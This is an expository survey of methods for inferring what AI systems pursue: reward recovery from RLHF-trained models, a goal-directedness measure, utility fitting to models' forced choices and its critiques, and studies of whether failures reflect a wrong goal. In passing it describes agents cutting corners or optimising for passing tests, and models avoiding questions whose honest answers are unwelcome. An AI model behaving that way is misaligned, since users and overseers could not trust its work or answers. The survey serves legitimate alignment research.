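The proof assumes a programming language in which those lines are few. One could design a language that gave the sensible explanation the shortest code, but this would assume in advance that the sensible explanation is the right one.

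Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that a sensible explanation is much more complex than the ones in the list, because it would have to describe a person's biases in detail. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A complete explanation would have to include the size of each such effect. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, so any account of someone's mistakes contains judgements that their behaviour alone doesn't settle.

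Someone trying to help the agent could do badly if they are wrong about its reward. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result about a helper who knows nothing about the reward. Whatever the helper does, there is some possible reward on which it loses at least half as much as it could lose in the worst case.

Despite these results, an observer can still narrow down an AI system's objective. The perfect-maximiser explanation merely lists the policy, like the utility functions that fit any behaviour, and she can exclude it by allowing only rewards for outcomes. Mirror images remain, because they concern the same outcomes as the originals, but she can exclude them by assuming that the agent is better than chance at getting what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative because nobody can deduce them from behaviour alone. They think that people must share many of these assumptions,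 since people often agree about one another's motives. The same assumptions may be less reliable for language models. However, developers know how they trained a model and can examine its internal workings, and the theorem doesn't apply to an observer with that extra evidence.

### Recovering a reward from a language model

Researchers can test these methods by training a language model with a reward they have chosen and then trying to recover that reward from the model's output. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) used RLHF to make two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, write less toxic text. A toxicity classifier provided the reward. They then treated non-toxic text from the trained models as expert behaviour and toxic text from the models before RLHF as inferior, and fitted a reward that scored the expert text higher.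 They fitted only a single linear layer on top of the base model and kept the base model's parameters fixed. The fitting penalised the reward more heavily when it scored toxic text above non-toxic text.

Joselowitz and colleagues tested the recovered rewards on 500 sentences, half of them labelled toxic. The reward from the smaller model classified 84.15% correctly, and the one from the larger model 88.52%. If the original RLHF had gone badly, accuracy for the smaller model could fall to 50%, no better than guessing. They also used the recovered rewards to train models. On a standard set of prompts, the smaller model's probability of producing toxic text was 12.38% before any reinforcement learning, 6.71% after training with the original reward and 6.15% after training with the recovered one.

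This is weaker evidence of recovery than it may seem, because the accuracy figures measure agreement with labels on sentences, not with the reward that trained the model. Both recovered rewards slightly outperformed the original classifier on those labels, so they must disagree with it about some sentences. The original training barely reduced the larger model's probability of producing toxic text, from 23.65% to 22.16%, yet the reward recovered from this model was the more accurate of the two. Much of the accuracy may therefore come from what the base model already represented about toxic language, and from fitting the reward to examples the researchers sorted by toxicity.

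Joselowitz and colleagues also found the ambiguity that the theory predicts. Their 60 rounds of fitting the smaller model gave 60 different rewards. Of eight that classified about equally well, some heavily penalised toxic sentences, while others mainly rewarded harmless ones. They regard this as a strength, because developers can choose the one that suits their task. That is reasonable for finding a useful reward, but it doesn't help an auditor who wants to know which reward the model learned.

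In *Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025), several of the same researchers tried to reduce this ambiguity. They trained four models of 135 million to 410 million parameters, again to avoid toxic text. For each model family, they collected 20,000 pairs of completions, each with one from before training and one from after, and assumed that the later completion was better. Their failure-aware method concentrates on pairs that the fitted reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. It adds a correction to the reward, fitted only to these failures, and requires a wider gap between the two completions' scores.

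Patel and colleagues prove that the stricter requirement leaves fewer rewards that fit, as expected, since an added condition can only remove candidates. The true reward may be among those removed. If the later completion in some pair was the more toxic one, the method will push the fitted reward in the wrong direction.

On pairs from the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the best failure-aware version raised the F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, from 0.760 to 0.802. It found failures from the fitted scores alone, without toxicity labels. In a separate test, a 360-million-parameter model produced toxic text about 6% of the time when trained with a failure-aware recovered reward, compared with 9% with a standard recovered reward and 4% with the original reward.

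Patel and colleagues also measured the distance between each recovered reward and the original, after adjusting for differences in scale and zero point. They write that a version without labels came closest, but in their table the two versions without labels had distances of 0.82 and 0.85, compared with 0.69 and 0.71 for the two standard methods. Only the versions that used labels to find failures came closer than the standard methods, at 0.63 and 0.67. The reward that was best at telling the model's new behaviour from its old was therefore further from the true training reward than some that were worse at it, so a reward can predict behaviour well without being the one that produced it.

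Patel and colleagues want to try the method on models with more than 70 billion parameters. They acknowledge that data chosen for toxicity may not reveal a model's broader preferences. Toxicity was also a favourable case, since the researchers knew what to look for. An auditor of a commercial assistant would have to guess which contrasts matter. There may also be no single reward to recover, because such a model has usually been trained on several objectives.

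### How well any objective fits

Inverse reinforcement learning returns a reward function even for an agent that has no particular goal. We can also ask how much it helps to assume that an agent has a goal at all.

In principle, we could predict a chess program's next move from the physics of its chips or from its code, but it is usually far easier to assume that the program wants to win and knows the rules. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this approach the intentional stance. In his view, we are justified in attributing goals and beliefs to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour, even if the system has no internal goal.

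MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn this idea into a number, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). The observer first chooses a utility function U. For each level of expected utility that an agent could achieve, she finds the policy that achieves it but is otherwise as random as possible, so that she assumes nothing about the agent beyond its goal and its competence. In a single decision, these are the Boltzmann policies described above, one for each value of β, and there is a similar family for longer tasks. She then finds the policy π_β in this family that best predicts the agent and compares its predictions with random guessing:

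MEG_U(π) = max over β of E_π[ Σ ( log π_β(D | what the agent observes) − log(1/n) ) ]

The sum covers the agent's decisions D, n is the number of options in each decision, and E_π is an average over what the agent actually does.

MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse in the middle of a grid, with cheese to its left or right with equal probability. The mouse observes where the cheese is and moves towards it 80% of the time. The utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. The best prediction also puts 80% on the cheese, which requires a β of log 2, or about 0.69. The average log-probability of the mouse's choices under this prediction is

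0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50

Random guessing gives log 0.5 = −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's MEG. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

A mouse that always turned left would be just as predictable, but its MEG for cheese would be 0. It would get the cheese half the time, and assuming that it wanted cheese would not help predict which way it turned. MEG can therefore distinguish pursuing an outcome from following a habit, provided the observer measures it for the right outcome.

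MEG also applies to random behaviour. An exact maximiser of expected utility would choose at random only between equally good actions. Suppose the coding agent cuts corners at random in 12% of hard tasks, and that it produces working software if and only if it doesn't cut corners. Its MEG for working software in one such task is 0.33, about half the maximum.

Multiplying all the utilities by 2 doesn't change the score, because the best β is then half as large. Reversing their sign doesn't change it either, so a mouse that avoided the cheese 80% of the time would also score 0.19, with a negative β. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead. Scores add up over decisions, so ten separate choices at 80% give 1.9, more than a single perfect choice. Comparing the raw scores of agents that make different numbers of decisions would therefore be misleading.

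### Unknown goals

An observer who doesn't know what objective a system might have can use the highest MEG over a class of utility functions. MacDermott and colleagues suggest doing this for a content recommender that may be trying to change its users' preferences in some unknown way. In the mouse example, there are effectively only three utility functions, in which the mouse likes cheese, dislikes it or is indifferent. In larger problems, they represent the utility function with a neural network and adjust the network and β together to improve the predictions. This search can miss the best utility function, so it gives only a lower bound on the highest MEG.

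They tested both versions of the measure in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent gets 10 points in a goal square and loses 10 in a cliff square and 1 anywhere else. On 30% of moves, wind pushes it one square further towards the cliff than it intended. In the first experiment, the agent followed an optimal policy but made between 10% and 90% of its moves at random. As this proportion rose, its MEG fell towards 0, both for the true reward and for the best utility function the search could find.

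In the second experiment, MacDermott and colleagues made the task easier by extending the goal from one square to as many as four squares in each of two directions, and measured MEG for an optimal policy each time. MEG for the true reward fell, because when many policies do well, success is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for that reward. MEG for the best utility function remained high. The optimal policies headed for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that valued only those squares predicted the agent's behaviour better than the true reward did. The best-fitting objective was therefore not the one the policy had been computed to maximise, even though the agent was optimal and the reward was known.

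MEG may also fail to distinguish means from ends. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent can affect a distant outcome only through a nearer one, its MEG for the nearer outcome is at least as high. If the coding agent can satisfy a customer only through the code it delivers, it will score at least as high for the code as for the customer's satisfaction. An observer can therefore detect goal-directedness without following the consequences very far, but a higher score for the code doesn't show that the agent cares about the code for its own sake.

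### Goal-directedness in language models

Applying MEG to a language model is difficult. The observer must be able to run different policies in the model's environment, and the calculations may be infeasible in a large environment. She must also choose suitable outcomes. If she allowed any utility function over the text the model writes, every deterministic policy would get the maximum score, so MacDermott and colleagues say this measurement would not be very insightful.

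In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt and colleagues (2025) give the model a goal, so they don't need to infer one, and measure how much of its capability it uses to pursue that goal. They estimate the capability by testing the model separately on parts of the task. For example, suppose a model finds 90% of bugs when that is its only task, and can repair 80% of the bugs it finds. If it used these abilities fully, it should fix 72% of bugs in the complete task. If it fixes only 54%, it has achieved three quarters of what it could.

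Everitt and colleagues found that most of the models they tested were not fully goal-directed in this sense. The results were fairly consistent across tasks, and prompts intended to motivate the models had only a moderate effect. Unlike an ordinary success rate, this kind of test separates capability from disposition. But it tests how models pursue goals that people give them, so a high score doesn't show that a model would pursue anything without instructions.

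### In the eye of the beholder

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because a score reflects how well a model of the agent fits, and somebody has to choose that model. Two observers could therefore measure the same mouse correctly and report opposite results. The mouse that always turns left scores 0 if one observer asks about cheese, but 0.69 if the other asks which side it ends up on. Dividing the outcomes more finely can also change a score.

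An instrumentalist like Dennett, who judges talk of goals by its usefulness for prediction, can accept all this. Once the observer has chosen the outcomes, the class of utility functions and the conditions, the mouse's behaviour determines the score. The two results for the left-turning mouse don't conflict, because supposing that it wants to be on the left predicts its movements and supposing that it wants cheese doesn't. MacDermott and colleagues recommend treating MEG as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides about an agent's goal-directedness, so a low score may only mean that those variables leave out the outcome the agent was pursuing.

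This seems a good defence of a claim such as "wanting cheese predicts this mouse to degree 0.19". It is a much weaker defence of a single figure for how goal-directed a system is overall, because such a figure would require a privileged list of outcomes, and there is no agreed way to write one.

The instrumentalist also has to specify where the predictions should hold. MacDermott and colleagues point out that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if they differ in their first move and so spend their time in different places. A utility function may also predict well only because the outcomes it ranks highly coincide, in the conditions tested, with what the agent is actually pursuing. An observer can check by changing the conditions. If the mouse has always found its cheese under a lamp, she can move the lamp away from the cheese and see which one the mouse follows.

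## Whether language models' choices fit one utility function

A language model's answers to questions about its preferences are the easiest of its behaviours to collect in bulk. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models thousands of such questions and reported that a single utility function described the larger models' choices well. Later researchers have disputed how much this shows.

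### Fitting utilities to forced choices

Mazeika and colleagues wrote a list of 500 possible outcomes, ranging from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid impact that devastates the Earth. They gave a model two outcomes at a time and asked which state of the world it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. In most experiments they asked each question ten times and swapped the order of the options, so a model that always answered "A" would count as choosing each outcome half the time.

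The outcomes on the list form 124,750 pairs, too many to ask about. Mazeika and colleagues started with a random selection of pairs in which every outcome appeared equally often, and fitted utilities to the answers. They then added pairs of outcomes that had similar estimated utilities and had appeared in few questions, and fitted the utilities again.

Their statistical model is Thurstonian, after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It treats the utility of an outcome as a random draw from a normal distribution, with a mean μ and a variance σ² for each outcome. The language model chooses as if it drew a value for both outcomes and took the higher one. The probability that it chooses x over y is

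P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

Suppose a fall in global poverty has a mean utility of 1.0 and a variance of 0.25, while a kayak has a mean of 0.4 and a variance of 0.39. The means differ by 0.6, and the square root of the sum of the variances is √0.64 = 0.8. Since 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75 and Φ(0.75) = 0.77, the model should choose the fall in poverty 77% of the time. If a horse has a mean of −0.2 and the same variance as the kayak, the model should choose the fall in poverty over the horse 93% of the time, even if nobody has asked it about that pair.

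The Thurstonian model is more lenient than the axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern because it allows a language model to sometimes choose the outcome it values less. A language model can still fail to fit it. Each outcome keeps the same mean and variance in every comparison, so nearly 125,000 pairs must be fitted with 1,000 numbers. The outcome with the higher mean is always the more probable choice, so no set of utilities can reproduce a cycle in which a language model usually chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A.

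### Cycles, fit and scale

Mazeika and colleagues looked for cycles in sampled sets of three outcomes. They found fewer cycles in models that scored higher on the knowledge test MMLU, their measure of capability, and the rate was below 1% in the largest models. Random choices would produce cycles in 25% of sets, because two of the eight possible patterns of choices are cycles, so the largest models' choices were clearly more orderly than chance. But many of the sets were probably easy. Almost anyone would rank a fall in poverty above a kayak and a kayak above an asteroid impact, so a low overall rate is weak evidence of consistency among outcomes of similar value.

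The fitted utilities also predicted choices that Mazeika and colleagues had left out of the fitting, and these predictions were more accurate for larger models. Some options were lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100. In more capable models, the utility of a lottery was closer to the average utility of its prizes. Expected utility theory requires the two to be equal, but the fitting method did not impose this.

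Mazeika and colleagues also trained linear probes, simple formulas that predict an outcome's utility from the model's internal activity as it reads about the outcome. In the largest models, the probes explained choices almost as well as the directly fitted utilities did. This result shows that the model contains information about the ranking, but not that it uses this information to choose, so the result is only weak evidence of an internal goal.

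Autenrieth (2026), in *How AI Systems Think About Education*, applied the method to GPT-5.1 with 144 teaching scenarios. He asked the model about each of the 10,296 pairs ten times and found that 99.78% of sampled triples contained no cycles. The fitted utilities agreed with 92.79% of the model's preferences. The scenarios covered 48 teaching principles, with one scenario that followed each principle, one that was neutral and one that contradicted it. Much of the consistency may therefore come from a general preference for good teaching over bad.

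### When a model may decline to choose

In their best-known result, Mazeika and colleagues concluded that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. To estimate such rates, they fitted a separate curve for each country, U(N) = a ln(N) + b, to the utility of saving N people there.

With a curve of this shape, a weak preference can produce a large ratio between the numbers of lives valued equally. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a is 0.2 for both countries and b is 0.46 higher for Japan. One life in Japan then has the same utility as ten in the United States, because 0.2 × ln(10) = 0.46. If the two variances sum to 1, however, the model would choose one life in Japan over one in the United States only 68% of the time.

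In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o about the 11 countries from Mazeika and colleagues' analysis, using two response scales. On a four-point scale with no neutral answer, the model favoured some countries over others, as Mazeika and colleagues had found. On a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, it chose "No preference" for every pair. Khan and colleagues did not repeat the whole analysis, because they averaged ratings and did not calculate exchange rates.

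Mazeika and colleagues argue that models express indifference in forced choices by always picking the same letter, whichever option it labels. Offered $3,000 or a car, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders. It always took the money when the sum was $10,000 and always took the car when the sum was $1,000. Across many models, utilities fitted after averaging over both orders predicted held-out choices much better than utilities fitted without averaging.

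This is a good explanation of the letter bias, but it doesn't explain the result about lives. If GPT-4o had been picking the same letter regardless of country, averaging would have given every country the same utility. The model seems to favour some countries when it has to choose, but not when it may decline. The two sets of ratings don't show whether the neutral answer better reflects how the model treats people or whether training taught it to give that answer whenever someone asks about the worth of lives. To predict the model's behaviour, one has to know whether it will be able to decline, as a chatbot usually can but a system that sends out rescue crews may not.

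*Mind the Gap* (2026) reports a similar effect when comparing the values models state in the abstract with the choices they make in concrete scenarios. Allowing neutral answers to the abstract questions removed weak preferences and made the two rankings of values agree much better. When the scenarios also allowed neutral answers, many models answered "Depends" or "Equal Preference" so consistently that the correlation fell to about zero or below. The same models can therefore show good agreement or none, depending on which questions allow neutral answers.

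### Order and wording

Khan and colleagues also tested whether changes that should not matter affect the answers of five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They took 180 questions from international opinion surveys and reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for an option's number instead of its text. These changes often shifted the models' answers by more than the standard deviation of human answers between countries.

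In another experiment, the models compared cover letters that differed in cultural tone, for example individualist or collectivist. Asking for an explanation before the rating significantly changed the results on three of the six cultural dimensions. Khan and colleagues used a temperature of 0, at which a model always outputs its most probable next token, so random sampling is unlikely to explain these shifts.

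Mazeika and colleagues had found the opposite in their own checks on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The utilities correlated strongly across seven languages, and also when the questions were rephrased, contained typing errors or used different option labels. They also stayed stable when the question came after long stretches of unrelated code.

These findings are compatible. A correlation over a list that runs from winning a fortune to global devastation depends mostly on the large differences, so it can stay high while many close comparisons change. Khan and colleagues mostly asked about matters on which reasonable people differ, where a small shift could change the answer. A utility function may therefore predict a model's broad ranking reliably but its choices between similar options poorly.

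### From a fixed list to ladders

The utility functions in these studies also cover only the outcomes used to fit them. Even the held-out questions pair two outcomes that both appeared in the fitting, and a list of mean utilities for 500 outcomes gives no prediction about a 501st. To predict choices about a new outcome, an observer has to know which features of the outcomes the model responds to, and whether its choices change sensibly when those features change.

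In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) designed a test of this. They started from the same list, which they count as 510 outcomes, and kept those with a quality that could be stronger or weaker. Claude Opus 4.6 turned each of these into seven statements, ranked from least desirable (T1) to most desirable (T7), with the original as T4. Its instructions included the example of a generator that improves from poor to excellent. A model that prefers the original outcome to some alternative, and an improved version to the original, should also prefer the improved version to the alternative.

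A badly written ladder could cause a failure, so human reviewers revised 35 ladders and another model, GPT-5.5, checked all 146. For a ladder to pass, GPT-5.5 had to choose the better of two tiers at least 95% of the time and put all seven tiers in the intended order. It also looked for steps that changed something other than the intended quality. In total, 100 ladders passed.

Ajayi and colleagues then compared every tier with 30 fixed statements from outside the ladder. They ran 20 trials for each pair, ten in each order, for about 420,000 questions per model. Each combination of a ladder and a comparison statement gives a curve of seven win rates, so each model has 3,000 curves. Strict monotonicity is the percentage of curves that never fall from one tier to the next.

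Suppose a model chooses the seven tiers 2, 4, 7, 10, 13, 15 and 18 times out of 20. The win rates are

0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65, 0.75, 0.90

and the curve passes. If the model chooses T5 only 9 times, the rates become

0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.45, 0.75, 0.90

and the curve fails, because the model chose T5 less often than T4. A curve that stays at the same value throughout also passes.

Across 16 model configurations, an average of 59.5% of curves passed. The highest score was 80.1%, for Opus 4.6 with reasoning on, meaning that it worked through each question in writing before answering. The lowest was 10.1%, for a version of GLM-4.5 that had only been pretrained. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 comes in three sizes, so Ajayi and colleagues could compare the effects of size and reasoning.

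| Model | Strict monotonicity, reasoning off | Strict monotonicity, reasoning on | Significant upward trend, off | Significant upward trend, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Standard | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |

Nano did better with reasoning than Standard did without it, and Mini beat the larger Standard both with and without reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B, a much older and smaller model, scored 60.0%. This conflicts with Mazeika and colleagues' claim that coherence rises with scale, at least on this measure. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that training small models to imitate larger ones may make them more consistent, but they did not test this.

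Reasoning does not help all models as much as it helps GPT-5.4. Opus 4.6 improved only from 76.0% to 80.1%, and the instruction-trained version of GLM-4.5 fell from 79.5% to 70.7%.

Scores also varied by subject. With reasoning on, the average was 89% for outcomes about life and species but 39% for personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues think the models may be reproducing disagreements in their training text. This is plausible, but the averages cover only four ladders on life and species and three on personal freedom.

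### How strict the ladder test is

A curve fails if it dips anywhere, however slightly. If each of the six steps had an independent 8% chance of a dip, about 60% of curves would pass, close to the average Ajayi and colleagues found. By the same arithmetic, Nano's 25.3% pass rate corresponds to a dip at about one step in five. Most models therefore ranked most neighbouring tiers correctly or as equal.

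Some dips could be due to chance. If a model's true win rates were exactly those of the passing curve above, and each of the 20 answers were an independent draw, the observed curve would still contain at least one dip about 60% of the time. A perfectly ordered model could therefore score 40%, about the same as GPT-5.4 Standard without reasoning.

This probably overstates the problem, because the trials ran at temperature 0, and Ajayi and colleagues report that most win rates were near 0 or 1. If a model always rejects the first three tiers and always accepts the other four, repeating the questions produces no dips. Ajayi and colleagues describe a resampling check that would estimate how many failures chance could explain, but they don't report its results, so we can't say how much of the gap below 100% is noise.

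Temperature 0 also makes the 20 trials less informative than they appear. If the ten answers in each order are nearly identical, the trials provide little more than two observations. A dip then usually means that the model changed its answer in at least one order when the tier changed. This is a real inconsistency, but it may reflect sensitivity to the new wording more than confused values.

A model's choices can also fail the test while fitting a Thurstonian utility function perfectly. Suppose one tier's mean utility is 0.6 above the comparison statement's, and the square root of their summed variances is 0.8. The tier's win rate is then 77%. If the next better tier has a mean 0.7 above the statement's but a larger variance, so that the square root is 1.0, the win rate falls to 76% even though the mean utility is higher. Ajayi and colleagues are therefore testing a stronger condition than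 the one Mazeika and colleagues fitted.

However, a model can pass without responding to the ladder. If the comparison statement is a catastrophe, a sensible model chooses every tier over it, and the curve is flat. Opus 4.6 had unusually flat average curves, and only 58.0% of its curves with reasoning on showed a significant upward trend. In all three GPT-5.4 models, reasoning raised strict monotonicity but made significant trends less common, so part of the rise in monotonicity may come from flatter curves.

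Ajayi and colleagues used several weaker measures to check whether the failures were random. The upward trend in the table comes from the Jonckheere–Terpstra test, which checks for a tendency to choose higher tiers more often, even with some reversals. On average, 77.2% of curves passed. But the test assumes the 20 trials are independent, so this figure is probably too high at temperature 0. They also fitted the closest curve without reversals to each set of win rates. These curves explained 93% of the variation on average, but they could either rise or fall steadily.

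Held-out prediction is the most informative of the weaker measures. For each ladder, Ajayi and colleagues used 80% of the 210 pairs to fit

log-odds of choosing the ladder statement = α + β(t − 4) + γ_c

where t is the tier and γ_c is an adjustment for comparison statement c. They then predicted the choices in the other 20%. If we pick one trial that the ladder statement won and one that it lost, the formula gives the first a higher probability 91.8% of the time. When they shuffled the tiers, this fell to 66.4%, so the tiers contributed a good deal. Tier helped prediction significantly for 95.1% of the combinations of ladder and model.

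This formula is a simple utility model that gives each tier a utility rising by β per step and the comparison statement a utility of −γ_c. One utility function per ladder therefore predicts most held-out choices, even for models that often fail the strict test. The held-out pairs reused tiers and statements from the fitting, so this result does not show that the utilities extend to new outcomes.

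The strict test does detect an inconsistency that the cycle counts missed. When two tiers of the same ladder appeared side by side, GPT-5.4 Standard without reasoning chose the better one 99.0% of the time, yet only 41.3% of its curves passed. Its choices did not reliably reflect the ranking of the tiers when it compared each one with something else. People also judge options differently when they see them together than when they see them separately. Ajayi and colleagues tested no people, so we don't know what score a reasonably consistent person would get.

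The results support describing these models with an approximate utility function, but not treating the fitted numbers as exact enough to predict every choice.

### From stated preferences to actions

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which their choices show. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies the distinction to language models by comparing the principles they endorse in general with their decisions in detailed scenarios. According to *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026), the models' decisions diverged substantially from the principles they endorsed.

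Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, object that the scenarios were hypothetical. A model told that it controls a runaway trolley has no reason to think that anyone's life depends on its answer. On this view, the gap is between two kinds of statement. The same objection applies to most of Mazeika and colleagues' work, since the models never received the things they chose, such as a kayak.

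Wang and colleagues instead made 20 models carry out whatever task they chose. In one experiment, the models could do a certain number of items or twice as many, for example converting 20 or 40 temperatures to Celsius. Most of them chose the shorter version more often when the work was tedious than when it was creative, even for the same length of output. In another experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer, and they strongly avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. The size of the effect implies that they would choose such a question over an otherwise equal one about 14% of the time.

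More capable models had fewer cycles in their choices between questions (a correlation of −0.67). Some cycles came from a habit of picking the first or second option, and when Wang and colleagues excluded the models with the strongest habits, the correlation was −0.60. In a third experiment, which used professional tasks, the correlation after the same exclusion was only −0.25, which could easily be due to chance. So the link between capability and coherence extends to some real choices, but perhaps not to all.

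In economic experiments, real stakes encourage people to choose what they want because they care about the payoff. Having to do a task is a stake for a model only if it matters to the model which task it does, which the experiment was partly meant to find out. But the choice did determine what the model did next, so it is better evidence about behaviour than an answer about kayaks.

Wang and colleagues call these preferences dispositions to choose. They gave each question a single score, much like a utility, and then estimated how 15 features of the questions affected the choices. The scores cover only the questions on the list, so in this case the profile of dispositions, such as a tendency to avoid unwelcome truths, is more useful for predicting choices about new questions than the single ranking it came from.

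The evidence that preferences carry over into other behaviour is mixed. Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire, and found that the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. They also retrained Llama 3.1 8B to give the same A-or-B answers as a simulated citizens' assembly. Its agreement with the assembly rose from 73.2% to 90.6%, while the share of open-ended questions in which it named its highest-utility option fell from 36.6% to 30.0%. The link between forced choices and free answers therefore mostly persisted after the utilities changed, though it was already weak in this small model.

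Other studies found less consistency. Wang and colleagues report that *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) found only moderate internal coherence in models' revealed preferences. They also cite work by Huang and others in which different models stated almost identical values but often did not act on them.

In a more direct test, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) offered models outcomes they preferred as incentives for better work and found no reliable effect. The models may not have believed the offers, or may already have been working as well as they could. But if a model ranks an outcome high in forced choices and makes no extra effort to get it, the fitted utility describes how the model answers such questions, and we can't assume that it is a goal the model pursues in its work.

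## Whether failures look like the pursuit of one wrong goal

If a model pursues a wrong goal, its failures should resemble one another. An agent whose goal is a passing test report should mishandle the same project in much the same way each time, while an agent that loses track of the task may fail differently on every attempt. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) gave models the same tasks many times to see which pattern their errors fit better.

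### Bias and variance

They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the correct one. Variance measures how widely separate attempts scatter around that average. Statisticians normally use this formula to compare models trained several times, but Hägele and colleagues run one trained model repeatedly. They define error-incoherence as variance divided by error, with each summed over all the questions first. It is 0 if the model gets the same result every time, and it approaches 1 as the bias disappears.

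Suppose two coding agents each attempt the same task many times, and the task has four unit tests. A passed test counts as 1 and a failed test as 0, and the error is the average of (1 − result)². Agent A always passes the first three tests and always fails the fourth. Agent B fails each test at random in a quarter of its attempts.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average result on each test | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 |
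| Bias² | (0 + 0 + 0 + 1) / 4 = 0.25 | 0.25² = 0.0625 |
| Variance | 0 | 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875 |
| Error | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Error-incoherence | 0 | 0.75 |

The agents fail equally often, but only agent A fails as we would expect of a system with a wrong goal. It might be putting speed ahead of whatever the fourth test checks, or it might just not know how to pass that test.

More generally, an agent that fails every test at random with probability p has an error of p, a bias² of p² and a variance of p(1 − p). Its error-incoherence is therefore 1 − p, which rises as random failures become rarer.

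### What the experiments measured

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and open Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. These are all 2025 models, so the results may not hold for current ones. Each model attempted each question at least 30 times.

Two of the tests were multiple-choice exams: the knowledge test MMLU and GPQA, which covers advanced science. The researchers varied the worked examples in the prompt as well as the random sampling, and they asked the Claude and OpenAI models for a probability for each option so that these models could express doubt. Let f be the probabilities from one attempt and f̄ their geometric average over all attempts, rescaled to add up to 1. The main measure for these exams was

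average of −log f(correct) = −log f̄(correct) + average of KL(f̄ ‖ f)

The terms on the right are the bias and variance parts, and KL is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. A version with squared distances gave similar results.

On SWE-bench, where agents repair real software, Hägele and colleagues scored unit tests as in the invented example. They also used safety questions from the Model-Written Evals collection, which ask, for instance, whether a model would accept changes to its training objective. For these questions, the target was the answer labelled as safe. When they removed the answer options, no single response was correct, so they could measure only how much the responses differed.

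In the last experiment, the researchers trained small transformers, the kind of network used in language models, to imitate an optimiser that takes many small steps towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. The transformers had between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, and each had to produce 2,048 steps in a row, predicting each step from its own earlier predictions.

### Longer reasoning

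In all these settings, error-incoherence was higher where models reasoned for longer or took more actions. In an extreme example, Sonnet 4 was asked a safety question about being disconnected and switched between the two answers on almost every attempt, but Hägele and colleagues chose this question because its variance was among the highest.

Models reason longer on harder questions, so difficulty could explain the pattern. Hägele and colleagues therefore split the attempts at each question at the median reasoning length. Accuracy was similar in the two groups, but the longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence. They found the same on SWE-bench when they grouped attempts by number of actions.

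The main result does not follow trivially from models making more mistakes on harder tasks, although some readers thought it did. Those mistakes could have been consistent, since a model that lacks a piece of knowledge may give the same wrong answer every time. For random failures on pass-or-fail tests, error-incoherence is 1 − p, where p is the probability of failure, so it even falls as failures become more frequent.

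*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* (2026) offers a better objection. A long chain of reasoning can make more of the options look plausible than a short one, so answers from longer attempts at the same question might vary more because of the question, whichever model answers it. The correlation would still hold, as the critique accepts, but we couldn't conclude from it that models lose track of a goal as they work.

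### Larger models

Model size had no such consistent effect. In the Qwen3 family, larger models had lower error-incoherence on easy MMLU questions and somewhat higher error-incoherence on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Both bias and variance shrank with size, but on the hardest questions variance shrank more slowly than bias. The Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families mostly followed the same pattern, except that Llama 3's error-incoherence did not rise with size on the hardest MMLU questions.

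In a forum post, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM (2026) accuses the paper of selective emphasis because its abstract highlights the settings in which larger models were more incoherent. RobertM points out that error-incoherence fell with size for Gemma 3 on four of the five groups of questions, and regards the rises for Qwen3 as noise. One of the paper's authors replied that the relationship is complex, but that greater capability does not consistently reduce error-incoherence. The evidence supports that claim, but not a general rule that failures become less consistent as models get larger.

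In the imitation experiment, bias fell much faster than variance as the transformers got larger. Hägele and colleagues infer that models learn the right objective before they learn to pursue it reliably. But as RobertM objects, the smaller transformers got stuck because they lacked the capability to keep following the optimiser's path, not because they were pursuing a different objective. The experiment also measured a different kind of variance, which came from different starting points rather than random sampling, since the transformers always produced their most probable next token.

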